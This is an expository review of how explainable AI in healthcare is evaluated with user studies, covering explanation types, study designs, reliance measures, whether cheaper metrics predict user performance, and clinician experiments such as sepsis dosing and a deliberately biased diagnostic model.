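# User studies as the standard for evaluating explainable AI in healthcare, and their practical limits

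## Explanation tools and how they are tested on people

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) refers to methods that show people why a model produced a given output. In healthcare, the output might be a diagnosis, a risk score or a measurement, and the reader is usually a clinician who must decide whether to act on it. Many medical models are neural networks whose internal numbers clinicians cannot interpret, so developers display an explanation next to the output. To test whether these explanations help, researchers run user studies, in which people use or judge an explanation while the researchers measure their behaviour or their answers.

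*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which sonographers, the specialists who perform ultrasound scans, used a model that estimates the age of a fetus from one image of its head. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, abdomen and femur and comparing the results with a growth chart. *Enabling faster and more reliable sonographic assessment of gestational age* (Lee, Willis and colleagues, 2022) points out that this measuring takes time and depends on who does it, and that an accurate age matters for planning prenatal care and spotting growth disorders. If a sonographer looks at an image and guesses 100 days, but the model estimates 130, the sonographer has to decide whether to change the guess and by how much.

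### What an explanation looks like

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the image. One common method computes how much the model's output would shift if each pixel changed slightly, and paints the pixels with the largest effect in warm colours. On the head scan, a red patch might sit over the cerebellum. Heatmaps are the default in fetal ultrasound. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of AI that recognises standard fetal views, and 48 of them used a single family of heatmap techniques, class activation mapping. A heatmap shows the sonographer that the cerebellum mattered, but not whether its width, brightness or texture moved the estimate. *GANterfactual*, a paper on explanations for people without medical training, likewise notes that users who know which area was important still have to work out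 why.

Feature importance assigns a number to each input. A second model might use the three standard measurements and have an average estimate of 150 days. For this fetus, the display might show head −14 days, femur −8 and abdomen +2, which brings the estimate down from 150 to 130. SHAP, a technique borrowed from game theory, divides the difference from the average among the inputs in this way. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) collected 82 healthcare user studies, and SHAP was the most common technique in them. Some kind of feature importance appeared in 58 of the 82, counting heatmaps, where the inputs are pixels.

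An explanation by example shows the user similar past cases. The sonographers saw head scans of known age, with boxes around the regions that resembled the new image. Their model computes its estimate from these resemblances, so the examples are part of the calculation. This may not be true of a tool that looks up similar scans after a separate model has produced its answer. The two designs can therefore differ in faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Nicolson and colleagues trimmed their model so that four examples covered on average 80% of its reasoning, but the sonographers were not shown the remaining 20%.

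A counterfactual answers a "what if" question. Software alters the scan just enough to change the model's estimate from 130 days to, say, 144, and the sonographer compares the two pictures. This can help explain why the model gave its estimate, which a heatmap does not, provided the altered picture could be a real fetus. Image generators do not guarantee that, but in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal scans from real ones. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, consider counterfactuals a poor fit for intensive care because clinicians there have no time to work through alternatives. They prefer heatmaps and feature importance in that setting.

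The last type is a written rationale, such as "The cerebellum is about 18 millimetres wide, which fits a fetus of 18 to 19 weeks." Clinicians write to each other in this form, so they need no training to read it. It is also the easiest type to get wrong without anyone noticing, because software can produce that sentence even if the width of the cerebellum did not affect the estimate.

### Who reads the explanation

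The sonographer needs to know whether to believe the estimate of 130 days for the fetus on the screen. Most research is meant for this kind of user. Of the 82 studies in the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 75 recruited people with medical training and 50 concerned decision support.

Patients rarely want the heatmap. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) held online discussions with 42 American patients in late 2022. The patients asked who had made the tool, how accurate it was and what data had gone into it, and one wanted to know "that people like me have been represented in the tests". Thirty-one of the 42 thought it important for the clinician to explain how the AI's result led to a decision. On this evidence, an expectant mother would want the sonographer to explain the due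 date, which the sonographer can do only with some understanding of where the 130 came from. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* argues for explanations partly because clinicians have a duty to explain decisions to patients, and partly because it is unfair to hold clinicians liable for an output they cannot inspect.

Auditors, who may be regulators, hospital staff or outside researchers, look for patterns across thousands of scans. An auditor might discover that the fetal-age model relies on text the scanner prints in the corner of the image, a flaw that no single case would reveal. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), dermatologists examined counterfactual skin images to work out which attributes drove the predictions of several melanoma classifiers. According to an account from Stanford's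 institute for human-centred AI (HAI), developers can correct a fault once an audit has exposed it. Only one of the 82 healthcare user studies had auditing as its purpose.

Explanations need to be tested separately with each of these groups of readers, because a heatmap that helps an auditor find the printed text may not help a sonographer with many patients waiting.

### Building a user study

The researchers first choose participants, ideally people who would use the tool at work. They then assemble cases with a known answer. If the model estimates fetal age, these could be scans from pregnancies that an early examination had already dated. Some cases must be ones where the model makes large errors, or the researchers cannot tell whether participants accept its mistakes. Next, they choose the conditions, which are the versions of the screen that participants see. Last, they decide which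 outcomes to measure, preferably before collecting data.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) used a within-subject design, in which every participant works under every condition. Its 85 clinical participants judged findings on X-ray images with the AI's suggestion shown alone, with a heatmap, with a written rationale, and with both. The design is attractive because each clinician serves as their own comparison. If a sonographer habitually overestimates gestational age by ten days, that error is the same in every condition and cancels out when the conditions are compared.

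Participants who go through several conditions change along the way. They get better with practice, get tired, or remember an image. Researchers counter this by varying the order of conditions between participants, swapping the images, or leaving a gap between sessions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the prediction before the explanation, and an exploratory analysis still found a pattern that depended on order. Some orders are also impossible, because nobody can judge a scan unaided after seeing the model's answer to it. The sonographers therefore went through their stages in one fixed order, at least a day apart, so any gain in the last stage could be due to practice.

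In a between-subject design, each person sees only one condition. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, split 200 people into four groups and showed each group heatmaps of a different accuracy. They had little alternative, because someone who has learned a model's rule from a perfect heatmap cannot unlearn it before trying a worse one. However, differences between people don't cancel out as they do when each person sees every condition. If the better sonographers are assigned to one group by chance, their skill looks like an effect of the explanation. Random assignment evens this out only when the groups are large, and specialists are hard to recruit in large numbers.

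Whichever design they pick, researchers need three conditions to isolate the effect of an explanation: no AI, the AI's output alone, and the output with the explanation. In an invented example, sonographers are off by 20 days on average when they work alone, by 14 with the model's estimate, and by 13 with the estimate and an explanation. A study with only the first and last conditions would report a seven-day improvement from "explainable AI", but six of those days come from the estimate. The explanation effect, the change from adding the explanation to the output, is one day.

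The last two conditions are enough to calculate that one-day figure. The unaided condition also shows whether clinician and model together beat the clinician alone, and it provides the first estimate that measures of reliance need. *LIMEADE* (2020) tested a recommender system that explained itself and took advice from its users. Participants preferred it to the baseline system, but the study lacked a condition with explanations and no advice feature. *LIMEADE* acknowledges that such a condition would have helped to isolate what the explanations contributed.

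### What the researchers measure

For fetal age, accuracy is the average absolute difference in days between the estimated and true age. Time is measured in seconds per image. Participants usually rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each case. These ratings mean little unless they are compared with accuracy, because an explanation that makes people more confident in wrong answers is harmful.

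Trust is a person's attitude to the system, and it is normally measured with a questionnaire. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), the shortest usable version has two questions: do you trust the machine's outputs, and would you follow its advice? The second question is about reliance, which is how far the system's advice changes what a person does, but the answer only records what people say they would do. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers who substitute one measure for the other can end up studying something they did not intend to. For example, a sonographer may distrust the model but follow it anyway at the end of a long shift, or trust it and never change an estimate.

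Researchers also test whether people can predict the model's output. They show participants a new scan with its heatmap, hide the model's estimate and ask them to predict it. People who understand how the model works should do better than chance. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people predict once before they see an explanation and once after, to measure any improvement. Baer and colleagues gave participants 20 practice trials and then 20 test trials on artificial time-series data, about which nobody could have prior knowledge. Participants predicted less well when the heatmap overlapped the truly relevant region by 70% or 55% than when it matched completely. Some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so a good score is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

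Asking people whether they understand is an even weaker test. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies from many fields and found that explanations generally increased people's sense of understanding, but results on objective tests of understanding were mixed. In the 2026 experiment, self-ratings tracked actual performance only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct.

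### Measuring reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers can express reliance as the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)**

The sonographer's first estimate was 100 days and the model's was 130. If the sonographer settles on 121, the weight is (100 − 121) ÷ (100 − 130), or 0.7, which means the sonographer moved 70% of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person didn't move, 1 means they fully adopted the advice, a negative value means they moved away from it, and a value above 1 means they overshot it. The formula becomes unreliable when the two starting estimates are close, because the divisor is then near zero and a trivial change produces a huge weight. Nicolson and colleagues dropped cases where the estimates differed by less than a week.

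In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, from the early 2020s, clinicians gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.44 and another clinician's advice 0.31. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) found that British general practitioners gave about equal weight to a cancer risk calculator and their own judgement.

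None of this reveals whether moving was wise. A weight of 0.7 is good if the model is right and bad if it is far off. For that, researchers need the truth, and Nicolson and colleagues propose a rule that compares the model with the person's own first estimate. Appropriate reliance means moving towards the model when it was closer to the truth than the first estimate, or not moving towards it when it was no closer. Under-reliance is failing to move towards a better model. Over-reliance is moving towards a model that was no better. With the same two starting numbers, the verdict depends entirely on the true age:

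| True age | Error of first estimate (100) | Error of model (130) | Sonographer moves to 121 | Sonographer stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 days | 25 days | 5 days | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| 105 days | 5 days | 25 days | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| 114 days | 14 days | 16 days | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

In the bottom row, the sonographer cuts the error from 14 days to 7 by changing the estimate to 121. The rule still counts this as over-reliance because the model was slightly less accurate than the sonographer's first guess. The rule is based only on the decision to rely on the model, so a study that uses it has to report the accuracy of the final estimates as well.

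Yes-or-no decisions have no distance to measure, so researchers count how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance in 22 experiments. If the clinician and the model are both right from the start, one common definition counts the case as appropriate reliance, while another excludes it on the grounds that agreement does not show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. Two studies can therefore report different rates of appropriate reliance for identical behaviour.

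A single overall rate can also hide whether explanations help people reject incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. They overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made participants more willing to agree with the AI, which raised the overall rate because the AI was right often enough.

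## Why tests with real users are treated as the standard

User studies need participants, and in healthcare that usually means busy clinicians. The alternative is a computational metric, a score that software calculates for an explanation without participants. Metrics are far cheaper, but many researchers hold that only a test with users can show whether an explanation is good. Their argument has three premises.

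People want explanations for a practical purpose. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need for explanations to things developers leave out when they define a problem. For example, a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. A doctor who can see the system's reasons may notice the omission. By contrast, Doshi-Velez and Kim think software for sorting post by postal code needs no explanation, because the problem is well understood or the mistakes do little harm.

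Researchers also usually have no correct explanation to compare a heatmap with, even when they can find out the correct answer, such as the true age of a fetus. Baer and colleagues had to invent both their data and their classifier to know what a correct heatmap looked like. Other researchers plant a known feature in artificial data, train a model on it and check whether the heatmap covers the feature. This works only if the model uses the planted feature. If it gets the right answers some other way, an accurate heatmap will score badly.

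The third premise is that metrics measure properties of the explanation, not how much it helps the user. A common test of faithfulness, called deletion, blanks out the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. A steep fall suggests that the model was using those pixels. The result depends partly on what replaces the pixels, and different faithfulness metrics can give conflicting results for the same heatmap. Even a perfect faithfulness score would show only that the heatmap matches the model, not whether a sonographer who sees the heatmap will reject an estimate that is 25 days off.

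If all this is right, the best way to judge an explanation is to compare how well sonographers date pregnancies with and without it. But a metric can predict whether an explanation helps without measuring that directly, just as a thermometer is useful for spotting infections though it does not detect bacteria. Researchers can only find out whether a metric does this by comparing its scores with how well people do when they use the explanations.

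### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task, or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a diagnostic system, which researchers should test by having doctors make diagnoses. They also want the system's explanations compared with ones that humans produce. For the fetal-age model, the comparison could be with a senior sonographer's explanation of the estimate to a colleague.

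Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. In a medical version, people recruited online could look at fetal head scans with heatmaps and guess whether the model will estimate the fetus's age as above or below 20 weeks. This level suits general questions, such as which explanations people can understand when they have very little time.

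Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. A researcher might count how many inputs a pneumonia model's explanation mentions, on the assumption that doctors find short explanations easier to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such evaluation when human experiments have already supported the assumption, when the method is immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical.

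Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to choose simple tasks and metrics based on findings from real tasks. They imagined a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, researchers could predict which method would suit a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that filling the table would be expensive, since each cell needs its own study.

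### Where the phrase "gold standard" came from

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that good performance on the real task "gives strong evidence of success". They make this claim only for application-grounded evaluation, and they never call user studies a gold standard. *Interpretability and Explainability*, a 2020 overview, also ties the claim to the real task. It states that the best test of a diagnostic system is to have doctors diagnose with it and compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.

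Later papers broadened the claim. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, state that user studies "are considered the gold standard" for explanation tools, particularly in healthcare, and cite Doshi-Velez and Kim. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, cite the same paper and apply the phrase to user studies and expert judgments in general. One of the user studies that Bombassei De Bona and colleagues describe had online workers guess how a model would classify huskies and wolves. Doshi-Velez and Kim would have called that study human-grounded, so calling such studies the gold standard gives them a status that the original paper reserved for tests with experts doing their own work.

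Doctors use "gold standard" in two ways. In diagnosis, it means the reference test that comes closest to the truth, such as a biopsy, and doctors judge cheaper tests against it. In treatment, it means the randomised trial. A user study is much more like a trial, with the explanation as the treatment. It can't be a gold standard in the diagnostic sense, because it doesn't show what the correct explanation was.

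Explanation research has not fully adopted the practices of drug trials. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) points out that drug developers run small studies before large ones, and that many drugs pass the early stages but fail the last, with the results still published. In computer science, a large study of an existing method is hard to publish, especially if the method fails. Drug trials also use placebos. The equivalent for explanations is a plausible heatmap unrelated to the model, which researchers can use to test whether people benefit from the information in a real heatmap or just from having something to look at.

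Srinivas, however, complains in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that the field has yet to settle on any gold-standard evaluation for its basic ideas.

### Do cheaper measures predict what people do?

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested two easier substitutes for a full user study. One was a proxy task, a simpler task used in place of the real decision, and the other was asking people what they thought of the AI. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

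In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's answer and its explanations.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
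| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that people prefer the explanation that shows similar plates and that the two explanations work equally well. In the real task, people preferred the other explanation, even though similar plates were much better at helping them catch the AI's mistakes. Asking people which explanation they preferred during the real task would also have led to the wrong choice.

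Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. People predicting the AI's answer must study the explanation, while people judging a meal can skip it and accept the answer. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking forced them to concentrate.

On the real task, people were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's answer, and 74% with both the answer and an explanation. The groups without explanations had only 18 and 19 people, so the six-point gain from adding explanations is less certain than the comparison between the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. The AI was simulated, so better models since 2020 do not make the experiment obsolete.

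#### Faithfulness scores

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, checked whether faithfulness scores pick out the most useful heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 online workers and compared six heatmap methods on three tasks, with about 240 people per task after screening. Participants studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images without any heatmaps. They did this three times. Some of them trained with heatmaps from one of the six methods, some trained without heatmaps, and some got a placebo heatmap that ignored the model. The score for each method was:

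**usefulness = accuracy after training with heatmaps ÷ accuracy after training without them**

A score of 1 means that the heatmaps did not help. In one task, participants had to work out that the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The best method was Grad-CAM, from the class activation mapping family common in fetal ultrasound. By the last round, people who had trained with it predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people who had trained without heatmaps. Its overall score was 1.34, and the placebo scored 0.95. In a task with two families of leaves, the six methods scored between 1.05 and 1.13. No method helped in the last task, on two species of fox that the model often confused.

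Faithfulness, measured by deletion, did not predict these results. Some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful in the two tasks where heatmaps helped. Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because, as with the cerebellum, they show where to look but not what to look for.

This result is weaker than it appears. The study compared only six methods, and one of the three tasks showed no benefit to predict. The methods' heatmaps also differed in how cluttered they looked, which could have hidden an effect of faithfulness. Participants had to predict the model's answer, which is the kind of proxy task that gave misleading results in the meal experiment.

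The 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues avoided the clutter problem because its heatmaps looked alike apart from their accuracy. As the heatmaps' overlap with the relevant region fell from 100% to 85%, 70% and 55%, people correctly predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the answers, where guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness therefore matters when the differences are large. But the drop from 70% to 55% made almost no difference, and the study could not determine whether 85% was worse than 100%. A metric can probably identify very inaccurate explanations, but a small improvement in its score may make no difference to users.

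#### Other metrics and ratings

Liedeker and colleagues did a similar comparison for counterfactuals, the "what if" explanations. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals from models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and calculated seven metrics for each one. Across all 85, only one metric was related to overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.31. That metric measures how much closer the altered case is to real cases of the new class than to those of any other class. People preferred counterfactuals with fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but richer ones for obesity. For heart disease, no metric had a statistically significant relationship with any rating.

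Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven metrics. On average, even their best type of statistical model did worse than guessing the mean rating. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric good enough to replace people should show a correlation at least that strong, which seems fair. Comparing the metrics with lay people's opinions is a bigger limitation, because opinions are a poor guide to performance.

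*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) studied professional analysts who used explanations from the same family as SHAP. Standard metrics were not positively related to how clear the analysts found an explanation or how confident they felt. Analysts were less confident with explanations that mentioned fewer inputs, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are better.

User satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of how good an explanation is. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an AI assistant to teach people chess and concluded that most explanations raise satisfaction, whether or not they are correct. If that holds in medicine, a study that finds clinicians more satisfied with an explanation than without one provides little evidence that the explanation is correct.

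These experiments are good evidence that researchers can't assume a metric or a rating reflects performance. They are weaker evidence about medicine, because none had clinicians making decisions about patients. However, intensive care doctors have also given explanations ratings that did not match their behaviour.

### Objections and replies

People can be persuaded by a false explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations made people almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns of a "white box paradox", in which a convincing explanation of wrong advice makes clinicians trust the system when they shouldn't. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports the related complaint that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations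 over ones that describe the model more accurately.

This is a serious problem for studies that collect ratings, but less so for studies that measure performance and include cases where the model is wrong, because being persuaded then leads to mistakes that researchers can count. Performance measures can still miss a false explanation. Suppose that software highlights the cerebellum on every scan, whatever the model used. Sonographers might measure more carefully as a result, and their estimates might improve. Researchers would count this as a success, even though the explanation was false. If a later version of the model began to rely on text in the corner of the image, the highlight would hide it.

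Two position papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) differ on how much weight to give metrics. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations exist to serve the needs of society, so only user studies can show their value. They want researchers to rely less on metrics. Based on 607 papers, they also say that most current user studies are poor enough to hold the field back. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) say that an explanation should usually be faithful and must be useful for a specific task. They want user studies to complement metrics.

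The cerebellum example supports Moshkovitz and colleagues, since only a test of faithfulness would catch the false highlight. But Pičulin and colleagues are right that researchers neglect users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, because the language model agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a small sample.

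#### Explanations for other purposes

Many explanations are not meant for a clinician deciding about a patient. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 53% said they had wanted to debug a model and 9% to comply with regulations.

The usual reply is that developers and auditors are users too, so researchers should test the tool on the work they do. Researchers could plant a fault in a model, such as a reliance on printed text, and count how many auditors find it with and without the explanation. The husky and wolf task was a simple version of this. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already listed better error detection and less discrimination as results that a study could measure.

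Legal and moral duties are harder to fit into this standard. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman argues that researchers should judge explanations by how much they improve decisions. One reader replied that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may sensibly refuse a tool that gives no reasons, even if it is more accurate than the average expert. Another argued that people deserve reasons as a matter of respect, even when those reasons lead them to choices the benchmark doesn't reward. Hullman accepted that a full account should cover cases where researchers have defined the decision wrongly. A user study can test whether radiologists adopt a tool, or whether patients understand its reasons well enough to challenge them, but it can't settle whether patients are entitled to reasons.

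#### Choosing the right task

A study can also fail because explanations cannot help people with the task it uses. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a test with four categories of breast cancer cells. After a short period of learning, people did almost as well as the neural network, so explanations of the network could not improve their performance. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the explanations were good.

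Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun propose checking for this before recruiting anyone. Researchers first write down the decision, the information available and how they will score each choice. Then they calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from information about the individual case. In an invented example, 90% of patients don't need treatment, so a doctor who never treats anyone is right 90% of the time. If an ideal doctor with all the patient data would be right 92% of the time, the data improves accuracy by only two percentage points. An explanation that helps doctors use the data can then add very little, and the researchers should find another task.

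A further check measures how much an ideal decision-maker could improve on the clinicians' own judgments by also using the patient data. If the possible improvement is very small, the clinicians are already using most of what can be learned from the data. Hullman and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment only if both checks show room for improvement. They would then compare the measured benefit with the largest benefit possible, because a three-point gain is most of what could be achieved if the limit was four points, but only a tenth of it if the limit was thirty.

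#### Speed

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* also reports the practical objection that small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could test. Testing with users too early can also lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept metrics instead when a method is immature. The results from Baer and colleagues suggest that a metric can rule out the worst candidates, but that choosing among the rest should wait for a user study.

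### What regulators ask for

Regulators care about how clinicians perform with a device, but they have said less about how to test its explanations. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. One of them emphasises the performance of the human and the AI together, not just that of the model. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Neither text requires a comparison of users with and without an explanation.

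An MHRA working group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists has gone into more detail. Its report, *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025), says that finding out how explanations influence behaviour requires involving end users, such as healthcare providers, and assessing how they use the explanations when making decisions. In a pilot study the group reviewed, explanations of individual cases increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy, but some clinicians relied too much on the AI. The group's expert recommendations are not legally binding on manufacturers.

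Alattal and colleagues also advise manufacturers to choose a model that people can understand directly whenever it performs about as well as a black box. In their example, which used 10,000 synthetic patient records, both of the simpler models were better than the neural network at separating patients at high and low risk of a heart attack.

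## Experiments with simulated patient cases

Testing explanations on medical decisions, rather than on tasks involving meals or huskies, requires clinicians. They are easiest to recruit for vignette experiments, in which they make decisions about written or on-screen patient cases.

### How a vignette experiment works

A vignette describes one patient, usually with an age, symptoms and test results, and sometimes with an X-ray or a photograph. Clinicians read a series of vignettes and choose a diagnosis or treatment for each. Researchers randomize whether the AI's advice on a case comes with an explanation and keep everything else about the patient identical, so a consistent difference in decisions must be due to the explanation.

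A vignette can also be a video. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American doctors watched a patient complain of chest pain. Some saw a white man and others saw a Black woman. Unlike real patients, the two were matched in other respects, so the researchers could check whether race and sex affected the treatment.

These experiments reach more clinicians than most other designs because people can take part from home, and researchers don't have to protect patients or modify a hospital's software. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 240 clinicians on social media in two days for *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, and gave each a $20 gift card. By contrast, one of the eight imaging studies that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*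 rates at low risk of bias had 35 neurosurgeons.

### Doses for patients with sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give. A program called the AI Clinician, trained on the records of 17,083 patients from intensive care units in Boston, sorts each patient into one of 750 groups and suggests doses for that group.

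Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each, in sessions that took about 65 hours of doctors' time in total. The first four patients were for practice. For the other 12, each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each:

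- the patient's data alone
- the data and a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI's suggested doses
- the data, the suggested doses and an explanation

The explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the average for the patient's group. It showed doctors why the program had put the patient in that group, but not why the group should get that dose.

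Nagendran and colleagues compared the doses that different doctors gave to the same patient. Fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml per hour between doctors who saw the AI's suggestion and those who saw only the data. When doctors also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 ml per hour. For the vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The suggestion influenced the doses, and adding the explanation had no measurable further effect.

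These shifts include changes in either direction, so part of the 90 ml per hour is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. The comparison between 90 and 85 is more reliable because both figures include that disagreement. However, the shifts varied widely, with standard deviations of 83 and 60 ml per hour, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the explanation.

The doctors may not have paid much attention to the explanation. They took 79 seconds per patient with the suggestion alone and 83 seconds with the explanation added, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that, with so many tiring decisions to make, doctors may have decided early whether to use the explanations. Several doctors also commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

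Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Trainees gave them 2.22 on average and consultants 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a doubtful measure of its effect, which fits the results of the meal experiment. But a doctor might also find an explanation useful because it exposes a bad suggestion, and would then follow the advice less closely. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities or show whether doctors relied on the advice appropriately, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients.

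### When the advice is wrong

US regulatory guidance has called for explanations as a way to limit the harm from a model's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations limit this harm. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. For each case, they judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

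Each clinician saw two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and the other three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray with each prediction. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article by Malcom and Smith, describes one of the biases. The model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Anyone who knew how to interpret the heatmap could therefore see the flaw.

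Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each type of advice. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

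The biased model did a lot of harm, and the heatmaps reduced it by only 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Given that interval, the heatmaps could have made the harm slightly worse or prevented almost two thirds of it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. It would be more accurate to say that they did not prevent most of it, and that the experiment was too small to tell whether they helped a little. With the standard model, the effect of explanations was also small, at 1.5 points.

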